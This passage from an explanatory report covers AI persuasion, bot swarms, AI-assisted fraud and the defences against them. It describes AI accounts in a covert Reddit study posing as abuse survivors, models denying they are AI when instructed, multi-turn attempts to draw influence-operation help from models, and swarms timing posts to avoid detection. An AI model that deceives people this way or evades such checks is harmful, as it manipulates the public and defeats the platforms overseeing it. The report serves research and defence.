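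The researchers scored participants from 0 to 1, combining the share of bots they caught with the share of their accusations that were correct. Men scored 0.45 and women 0.44. If the score covers all 305 accounts, calling every account a bot would have scored about 0.42, which is almost as high. The 37 participants who were not native English speakers scored 0.15. Combining people's reports with software predictions worked better than either alone.

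### The covert experiment on Reddit

The best-known test outside a research platform was run on people who had not consented. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts reply to posts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Users there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478 of them after excluding those later deleted.

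| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the poster's inferred personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The comparison with people favours the AI because the human figure covers all ordinary replies, including careless ones, while each AI reply had beaten 15 other drafts in a tournament. Comparing the AI with individual members is fairer, and by that measure its personalised replies matched the 98th percentile of the forum's experienced persuaders. But the researchers excluded 55% of the posts, and the AI's success rate would be too high if people it failed to convince were more likely to delete their posts. The forum's members had also asked for counterarguments, unlike most people on social media.

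According to the abstract, no user suggested that AI had written the comments. Software may have detected some of the accounts. Alpert and Adams (2025) report in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed, although it is unclear whether it did so before or after learning of the experiment. The study did not test whether agreement among accounts is persuasive, because each post received only one AI reply.

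The ethical objections were serious. Neither the users nor the forum's moderators knew about the experiment while it was running. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, some of the AI accounts claimed to be rape survivors, or Black people who opposed Black Lives Matter. Another AI, which was falsely told in its instructions that the users had consented, inferred their age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts.

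The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked the comments by hand, according to the moderators' notice reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Disclosure would have made this design unfeasible, but the research platform with 80 bots shows that people can consent to meeting hidden AI accounts without knowing which ones they are. Checking comments for harmful content also does not replace consent.

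The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval and gave the lead researcher a warning. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish the results. The short abstract is therefore weaker evidence than a full paper with data others could check.

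### Coordinating without an operator

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes fake personas that people direct from swarms whose agents adapt with some autonomy. At the highest level it describes, the agents also revise their intermediate goals and divide up the work. Known campaigns seem closer to the human-directed kind. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, cites 968 accounts on X that American authorities linked to a Russian "bot farm" in 2024. AI helped run that operation, but this does not show that the accounts planned their own campaign.

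Some laboratory evidence suggests that agents can coordinate by themselves. Andrea Baronchelli, who works at City St George's and is one of the *Science* article's 22 authors, told the university that AI agents in earlier research had developed shared conventions without central control. But settling on a convention is much simpler than planning a campaign, and in an earlier version of the article, Schroeder and colleagues expect human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term.

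The argument does not require the accounts to be autonomous, because ten accounts run by one person look as independent as ten that run themselves. Autonomy would make fake agreement cheaper to produce, but no more convincing.

### Whether several AI voices change more minds

In an experiment reported in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same whether one agent presented them all or several took turns. Participants knew that they were talking to AI.

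People who met three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a scale from 1 to 6, while people who met one such agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Each group had only about 30 people, so the 95% interval for the 0.67-point difference is wide, at roughly 0.2 to 1.1. The difference was clear on only one of the two topics. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people rejected what the five said.

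It is worrying that people gave three agents more weight than one, even though the arguments were identical and the agents could easily have been copies of one system. But the single agent had no persuasive effect on average, unlike the much stronger AI debaters in one-to-one experiments. Adding agents may help less when a system already argues well.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two agreed. In a third, two agreed at first, then changed sides one after the other. On factual questions, people's answers moved furthest and fastest when all three agents opposed them throughout. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences between versions were smaller and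 less consistent. This is a reason to expect a weaker effect in political campaigns, which often concern values.

The clearest results measure how far people moved, whether towards the agents or away from them, and much of the movement went in different directions. Net movement differed by about 4 points on a 100-point scale between unanimous opposition and the gradual change of sides, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Some participants concluded from repetitive or scripted replies that the agents were putting coordinated pressure on them, and held their original view more firmly, so a clumsy swarm could damage its own cause.

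A single dissenter may be enough to weaken the effect. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs. People relied too heavily on the AIs when the AIs largely agreed, but one dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. A swarm cannot stop members of a real forum from objecting. However, the predictions in the study had correct answers, so they are a poor guide to political opinions.

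Older experiments with machines gave mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one in which people did not conform to a group of robots and another in which they did. None of these experiments tested the most important case, in which people believe the agreeing voices are human. People might then trust the voices more, or they might argue back more, as they did in one-to-one conversations.

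### Whether the change spreads

A swarm can shift public opinion only if it also affects people who never meet its agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how wording spreads through a mixed group of people and AI agents. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. The researchers measured how similar the group's descriptions had become by the end.

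| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents, but not clearly |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | Humans |
| 50% | 0.59 | Humans |
| 75% | 0.73 | Humans |

When the agents held a third of the places, they contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions, although nobody had told them to persuade anyone. They began with similar wording and changed it less than people did, which gave the group stable wording to converge on. If the same threshold applied in a forum with 1,000 active members, a swarm would need to add 500 accounts to make up a third of the total. A well-funded operator could run that many, but a platform would notice them more easily than it would notice ten.

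That threshold deserves little weight. The reported statistics are consistent with only one group of 24 having been tested at each proportion, so an unusual start in one group could have produced part of the pattern. People also have less reason to defend the name they use for a shape than their views on immigration.

A bot can also change whom people listen to. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes networks of real people that included one accurate AI account. Participants followed it and also tended to follow people whose views were closer to its own. In these networks, 51% said they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22% in the control group, so the bot kept its influence even though many people had noticed it. But the bot was helping people find correct answers, so a campaign that spreads falsehoods could not earn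 a following in quite the same way.

### Why simulated people are weak evidence

Researchers can avoid most of these ethical problems by having language models play the public as well as the swarm, as *IO Factory* (2026) does to simulate influence campaigns at scale. But researchers must then decide how the simulated public reacts. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that the results of such simulations depend on assumptions about how the agents behave and how the network connects them.

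In the experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analysed, the bots trained among simulated users whose opinions were a running average of the content they had seen. This assumption guarantees that anyone who sees enough posts in favour of a wealth tax will come to favour it, but real people can scroll past, disagree or become more hostile.

Replacing a fixed formula with language models does not solve the problem. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) finds that models also go along with a group, but we have no grounds to assume that they do so as often as people or for the same reasons. If one model plays both the swarm and the public, the two sides will also write and argue in similar ways, which could make agreement unusually easy.

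Simulation is more useful for testing detectors than for measuring persuasion, because testing a detector only requires realistic traces of the swarm's activity. Schroeder and colleagues recommend simulation for testing detectors and also suggest using it to find the limits of a swarm's persuasive power, but it cannot show those limits until its simulated people have matched real ones in an experiment.

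### The sceptics' case and the replies

Simon and Tadepalli argue that AI's persuasive ability in experiments has not led to comparable influence outside them, partly because attention is scarce. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a chatbot that argued covertly for two months had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign mostly reached a small group of users and had no detectable effect.

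Schroeder and colleagues accept the evidence about 2016 but attribute the failure partly to slow and expensive human labour, which AI would remove. This explanation is incomplete, because producing more content might have just given the same people more to read. Their better argument is that agents can join communities where members already read one another's posts. The chatbot experiment does not rule this out, because it tested only one chatbot, which did not try to look like a crowd.

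Platforms can also close the fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will try hard enough, since fake users inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. They acknowledge that this incentive is limited, because advertisers want human customers and people may leave a site full of bots, but they expect platforms to aim for a tolerable number of fakes rather than zero.

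The sceptics' most promising argument is that coordination leaves traces. Suppose two accounts each post about a topic in 5% of the hours in a month. If they are independent, they should post in the same hour about twice (720 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.8). Twenty shared hours would be suspicious, even if every post used different words. Marcus and colleagues propose looking for such improbable correlations, in the timing of posts and in how accounts' opinions change, instead of looking for copied text.

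Genuine campaigners also act together, and a goal in a football match makes thousands of strangers post at once. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to imitate such patterns. The Reddit accounts already waited a random time, typically around 15 minutes, before replying. Accounts that post at different times, in different places and with different opinions are harder to link, but they also do less to create the impression that everyone agrees. Nobody has measured how much apparent agreement a swarm could create while staying hidden.

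### An experiment that would test the weakest link

The largest gap in the evidence is between disclosed AI agents in short chats and hidden ones in a lasting community. Researchers could study hidden agents ethically by recruiting people to a private discussion platform for a month. Participants would consent beforehand, knowing that some accounts might be AI and might try to persuade them, but not which ones. The agents would argue about a minor policy, use only accurate claims and never pretend to be victims or experts. Afterwards the researchers would tell participants which accounts were AI and let them withdraw their data.

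The researchers would randomly assign each discussion group of 20 people to one of four versions:

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No AI accounts | How opinions change without them |
| One AI account that makes five arguments | The effect of the arguments |
| Five AI accounts that make one of those arguments each | The added effect of apparent agreement |
| The same five, with a label saying that one operator runs them | Whether people discount agreement that isn't independent |

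Participants would privately report their opinion and estimate how many others in the group shared it, once before the month began, once at the end and once some weeks later. The estimate matters because a swarm might change what people think is normal before it changes what they believe. To measure whether opinions spread from member to member, the platform could hide the AI accounts' posts from a randomly chosen quarter of each group. If those members' opinions still shifted compared with opinions in groups without AI, the change must have reached them through other people.

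The researchers have to randomise whole groups because members influence one another. Suppose half of a group saw the AI accounts and moved 6 points, then talked the other half into moving 4. Comparing the two halves would give an effect of 2 points, although the swarm had moved everyone by at least 4. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) also randomised whole groups, but for a practical reason. Its ten-minute discussions, mostly among five people, could start only once enough participants had arrived.

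This means the experiment needs many participants. People who talk together end up with similar opinions, so 20 people in one group provide less information than 20 strangers. If 5% of the variation in opinion lay between groups, the researchers would need nearly twice as many participants as in an ordinary experiment. They would need about 39 groups per version, or roughly 3,100 people across the whole experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two versions. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many people.

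Consent would make participants more suspicious than ordinary users, and payment would make them read more carefully. Both effects would be similar whether participants saw one AI account or five, so comparing the two versions would still be informative. If five accounts changed people's views no more than one did, a swarm would mainly be a way to reach more people, and the limits on accounts and attention would matter more than its ability to imitate a crowd.

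## Choosing defences and checking that they work

A defence can reduce the harm AI does without detecting the AI. A bank that holds a suspicious payment for a day protects the customer whether a person or a machine made the scam call. Lowering any factor in the harm calculation lowers the result, so a safeguard at a late stage of a scam can offset an increase at an earlier stage.

### How much a safeguard has to stop

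In the phishing test at Braunschweig, 1,000 generic AI-written emails would get about 37 clicks and 1,000 personalised ones about 100, which is 2.7 times as many. If nothing else changed, harm would rise by the same factor. A new safeguard that acts after the click could restore the old level if it stopped 63 of those 100 cases:

**share to stop = 1 − (1 ÷ increase) = 1 − (1 ÷ 2.7) ≈ 63%**

| Increase | Share a new safeguard must stop |
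|---|---|
| 1.8 times (personalised phishing, comparing similar employees) | 44% |
| 2.7 times (personalised phishing, headline figure) | 63% |
| 7.7 times (most a scam gang could grow by automating its conversations) | 87% |
| 100 times (a hundredfold rise in attempts) | 99% |

To offset the added risk from better phishing emails, a safeguard has to be new. An organisation that already required a login code before the emails improved can't count that protection again.

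Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99% if they failed independently. But their failures are often linked, because a victim who believes the attacker's story may hand over both the password and the one-time code.

### Reducing reach

Email filters stop most malicious messages, but at high volume even a small failure rate lets many through. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health, which has about 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even with a 99.9% success rate, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could get through each month. That is less than one per employee, but 100 times as many attacks would raise it to about 65. Filters also have few signs to detect when AI writes a different, natural-sounding message for each person, as the Braunschweig filter showed.

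Caller authentication makes it harder to display a false number. In the United States, telephone companies attach a digital signature to a call to vouch for the caller's right to use the number. The signature doesn't verify whose voice is on the line, and a fraudster can rent a genuine number. The signature's reliability also depends on the company that signs. In January 2024, a cloned voice of Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Lingo Telecom gave the calls the highest level of trust, although the number belonged to someone else. The company later paid a $1 million penalty.

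Account verification requires people to confirm a phone number or prove their identity before they can contact strangers. Criminals may pass a video check with a live face swap, and they can buy or rent identities, but paying for identities makes every attempt more expensive, which a filter doesn't do. Verification works best if the platform also closes fraudulent accounts quickly.

### Training staff to resist phishing

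*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence on staff training, from a trial at the same hospital system. The trial sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. Employees who clicked saw a lesson if they were in a training group and an error page if they were in the control group.

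| Subject of the email | Control group clicked | Trained groups clicked (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, or about an eighth. An attacker could cancel that gain by sending about 14% more emails, or by choosing a better subject. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, so employees who avoided one phishing email could still click on the next.

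The trial tested training as employers usually provide it, and most people learned little because they saw little of it. Only employees who clicked got a lesson, typically about 10% in a month. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% were formally completed. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues also found no link between click rates and how recently someone had taken the compulsory annual course.

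Their result is closer to those of earlier trials than to the industry's claims. They cite a trial of 14,000 employees in which training had no benefit and may have made people more likely to click. The team that ran it found in a later trial that emails warning staff of the consequences of clicking worked as well as lessons. An employer could therefore replace much of its training with occasional reminders and use the time saved for other controls.

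### Labels and warnings about AI

Labelling AI-written messages did not work as a defence against persuasion in the main experiment. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Although 92% of people who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions changed.

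This 2024 experiment used factual, logical messages, and PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* suggests that distrust of AI may affect such messages less than most. A label could matter more for a photograph, because people want to know whether the event it shows happened. Labels can also do harm, as in a study described by The Debrief in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

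A warning that AI may be trying to persuade people worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that tried to change their political views. Beforehand, some read a few sentences saying that AI can sound confident, may have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). It had no significant effect on general trust in AI. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

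The warning's benefit is well supported, but "half" is a rough figure. The average reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change without a warning. The two averages weight the topics differently, so their ratio is not a fair test, but the gap between a quarter and a half shows how much the percentage depends on the method. Some of the 8.42 points may also be ordinary drift, because the AI usually argued against people's starting views and extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people answer again. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentage suggests.

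People read the warning just before the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would still work after they had seen it 50 times. The warning could also make people less receptive to accurate advice. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer lesson, about 15 minutes, in which people played a language model in training. This also reduced persuasion, but neither people's self-rated knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the effect. A school could teach the longer lesson and a chatbot company could add the warning to its product, but a fraudster would do neither.

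### Calling back on a known number

Someone who receives an unexpected request for money can end the conversation and call the supposed sender on a number they already have. This works even if the voice or video is perfect, because the fraudster doesn't control the second call. Contacting head office exposed the Arup fraud, but too late to stop the payments.

The evidence for calling back comes from cases like this rather than from a trial like the hospital's. The method fails if the victim uses a number from the fraudulent message or obeys an instruction to keep the payment secret. A company can make the call harder to skip by holding any payment to a new account until a second employee has made the call. If a firm adds 40 new payees a month and each call takes five minutes, the calls take just over three hours a month. The number of calls depends on how many genuine payments go to new accounts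 and how many fraudulent requests look convincing, not on how many phishing emails arrive.

### Limiting what a successful attack can take

Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code or a physical security key. In 2019, Google reported that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Nobody who used only security keys fell for targeted phishing during its investigation. If an account had no second step before, even stopping 76% of attacks is more than the 63% needed to offset the rise in clicks.

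Login codes fail when a caller persuades the victim to read one out. A security key is harder to defeat because it checks the website's address and won't work on a fake site. Neither helps when victims log in and send the money themselves, as in the Arup case and in romance-baiting.

For those cases, a bank can delay the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay should help most against a story that depends on panic, such as a call about a kidnapped child, because it gives the family time to find out that the child is safe. It should help less against a fraudster who has spent two months earning the victim's trust and can prepare the victim for the bank's questions.

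Reimbursement protects the victim but doesn't take the money back from the fraudster. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to repay most people tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost. This gives the receiving firm a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. But the rules don't cover cryptocurrency payments or transfers abroad, and a fraudster can steer victims towards either.

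The last column of the table is a judgement, based on how each defence works, of what would happen if attempts rose a hundredfold. Nobody has tested these defences at that scale.

| Defence | Cost to honest users | If attempts rose a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Some genuine messages go missing | Fails unless it also becomes far more accurate |
| Caller authentication | Phones may show genuine calls as unverified | Still stops many false numbers, but not rented ones |
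| Account verification | Less anonymity; excludes people without documents | Holds fairly well, because attackers need more identities |
| Staff training | Working time | Fails, because most people eventually click |
| AI labels | Readers may doubt accurate AI-written information | Little protection at any volume |
| Warning about motives | May weaken honest advice | Could fade as people stop reading it |
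| Calling back | A few minutes per request | Holds if a payment cannot go ahead without it |
| Multi-factor authentication | Extra seconds; lockouts after losing a phone or key | Security keys hold; more codes leak |
| Payment delay | Late payments for genuine purchases | Strained if staff must review every case |
| Reimbursement | Higher charges and more questions from banks | Protects victims until the cost becomes too high |

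### Stopping misuse at the source

An AI company can train its models to refuse harmful requests and can use other software to detect abuse. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes testing two models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The legitimate requests are important because without them a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

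The models did less well in simulated conversations that built up to an influence operation step by step, responding appropriately 94% and 90% of the time. At the 94% rate, if the other 6% of responses all helped the attacker and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring can reduce this risk by letting the provider close the account before the twentieth attempt.

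Anthropic also tested whether models could run an influence campaign on their own. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks without them. Anthropic judged that these two models would still need substantial human direction. People can remove the safeguards from models they run on their own computers. Refusals also offer little protection when each message looks innocent, as in the early stages of a romance-baiting scam.

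Monitoring can detect an influence operation earlier than a social media platform's checks can. According to WDBO, Anthropic reported nine influence operations in September 2026 and said it could sometimes see one being built, before any posts were circulating.

Disclosure means telling people that they are talking to an AI. It would ruin a scam that relies on a fake lover or daughter, but the fraudster decides what the AI says, and models in the romance-baiting experiment denied being AI when instructed to. In honest political persuasion, listeners have a right to know, but telling them may not make the AI less persuasive, since people tend to argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

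Provenance marks record where a file came from. One kind attaches a signed record of which device or program made the file and of any later edits. Taking a screenshot usually removes it. The other kind, a watermark, is a pattern hidden in the image, sound or choice of words. Software designed for that watermark can detect it. Watermarks can survive some editing, but rewriting a text can remove its watermark, and an attacker can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

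A missing mark is poor evidence that something is genuine. Marks are more useful for confirming the origin of an authentic recording, if the publisher signs it and people check. Honest users may give up some privacy, and a photographer who used AI only to remove dust could find the whole picture labelled as AI. Software could keep up with checking files if the number of fakes rose a hundredfold, but most of the additional fakes might carry no mark.

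### What AI companies track

AI companies publish frameworks that say which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a set level of ability. Persuasion was one of four tracked risks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* took it off that list, leaving it to be handled through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

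OpenAI now lists manipulation as a risk again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements, names "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. But the framework sets no levels for this risk, and OpenAI prefers to monitor for it after release.

| Company | Where it tracks manipulation | Published test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal compliance framework, not the Preparedness Framework | None specified | None |
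| Google DeepMind | Main safety framework, marked exploratory | Changes in people's beliefs and behaviour | Described in words |
| Anthropic | Legal compliance framework, not its voluntary scaling policy | Refusals and simulated influence operations | Refers to tiers; its overview gives no figure |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold at the ability to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe additional harm. If a model reached this threshold, the company would require stronger protection against theft of the model and a review of its safeguards before release.

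Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of manipulation with 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a chatbot that had been told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers compared changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the flashcards on most measures, but it was not significantly different from Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not come close to the level that triggers an alert.

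That is a better test than counting refusals, because it measures what happens to people. But the report gives no number for the alert level, so outsiders can't tell what would count as "close" to it. A study of this size could also miss a modest improvement between models, and it tested brief contact with strangers, not weeks of trust-building.

Anthropic's voluntary policy sets thresholds for dangers other than harmful manipulation, including biological weapons and automated AI research, according to the company's July 2026 overview of its commitments. Its separate compliance framework does cover harmful manipulation. A fourth developer, xAI, also includes harmful manipulation among the abilities it assesses in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

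These frameworks fit ordinary fraud poorly because they concentrate on severe harm. OpenAI's definition gives as examples more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A million separate scams that each took $1,000 would cost as much, but might never count as a single incident. A better threshold for fraud would combine a measured compliance rate with the cost per attempt.

### The law in December 2026

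Fraud is already illegal, so a new law helps mainly if it makes fraud harder to commit or requires companies to stop it.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Ban on manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| European Union | Duties to tell people they are dealing with an AI, mark synthetic content and disclose deepfakes | In force since August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems |
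| United States | Consent required for robocalls that use AI voices | In force since a February 2024 ruling |
| United States | Ban on impersonating a government body or business | In force since April 2024 |
| United States | Extension of that ban to impersonating individuals | Proposed in 2024 |
| United States | NO FAKES Act, a right to control digital copies of one's voice and likeness | Proposed |
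| United States | AI Labeling Act and AI Disclosure Act | Introduced in 2023; not passed |

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, kept the ban on manipulation but gave companies with generators already on the market a few more months to add machine-readable marks to their output. The Act's labelling duty for text about matters of public interest doesn't apply if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a campaign could publish a reviewed AI leaflet without a label.

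Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* relates the labelling experiment to these rules and to the two American bills that failed. The experiment is a reason not to rely on labels to reduce persuasion. Labels could still be useful, because people may want to know the source of a message even if knowing it doesn't change their minds.

To enforce the American rule on robocalls, a regulator only has to show that the caller used an artificial voice without the necessary consent, not that the recording was deceptive. The rule against impersonating businesses covers someone who pretends to be a bank but not someone who pretends to be the victim's daughter, though other fraud laws would cover that. States also have their own rules. North Dakota and California, for example, require campaigns to disclose AI in text messages. California also requires developers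 of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which is one reason OpenAI wrote its second framework.

Schroeder and colleagues favour practical measures at several points rather than relying on companies to comply voluntarily. The case for binding rules is strongest where one company handles many attempts. If the number of anonymous callers abroad grew a hundredfold, police could not investigate them all, but a regulator could still fine a domestic telephone company that kept connecting their calls, as one fined Lingo.
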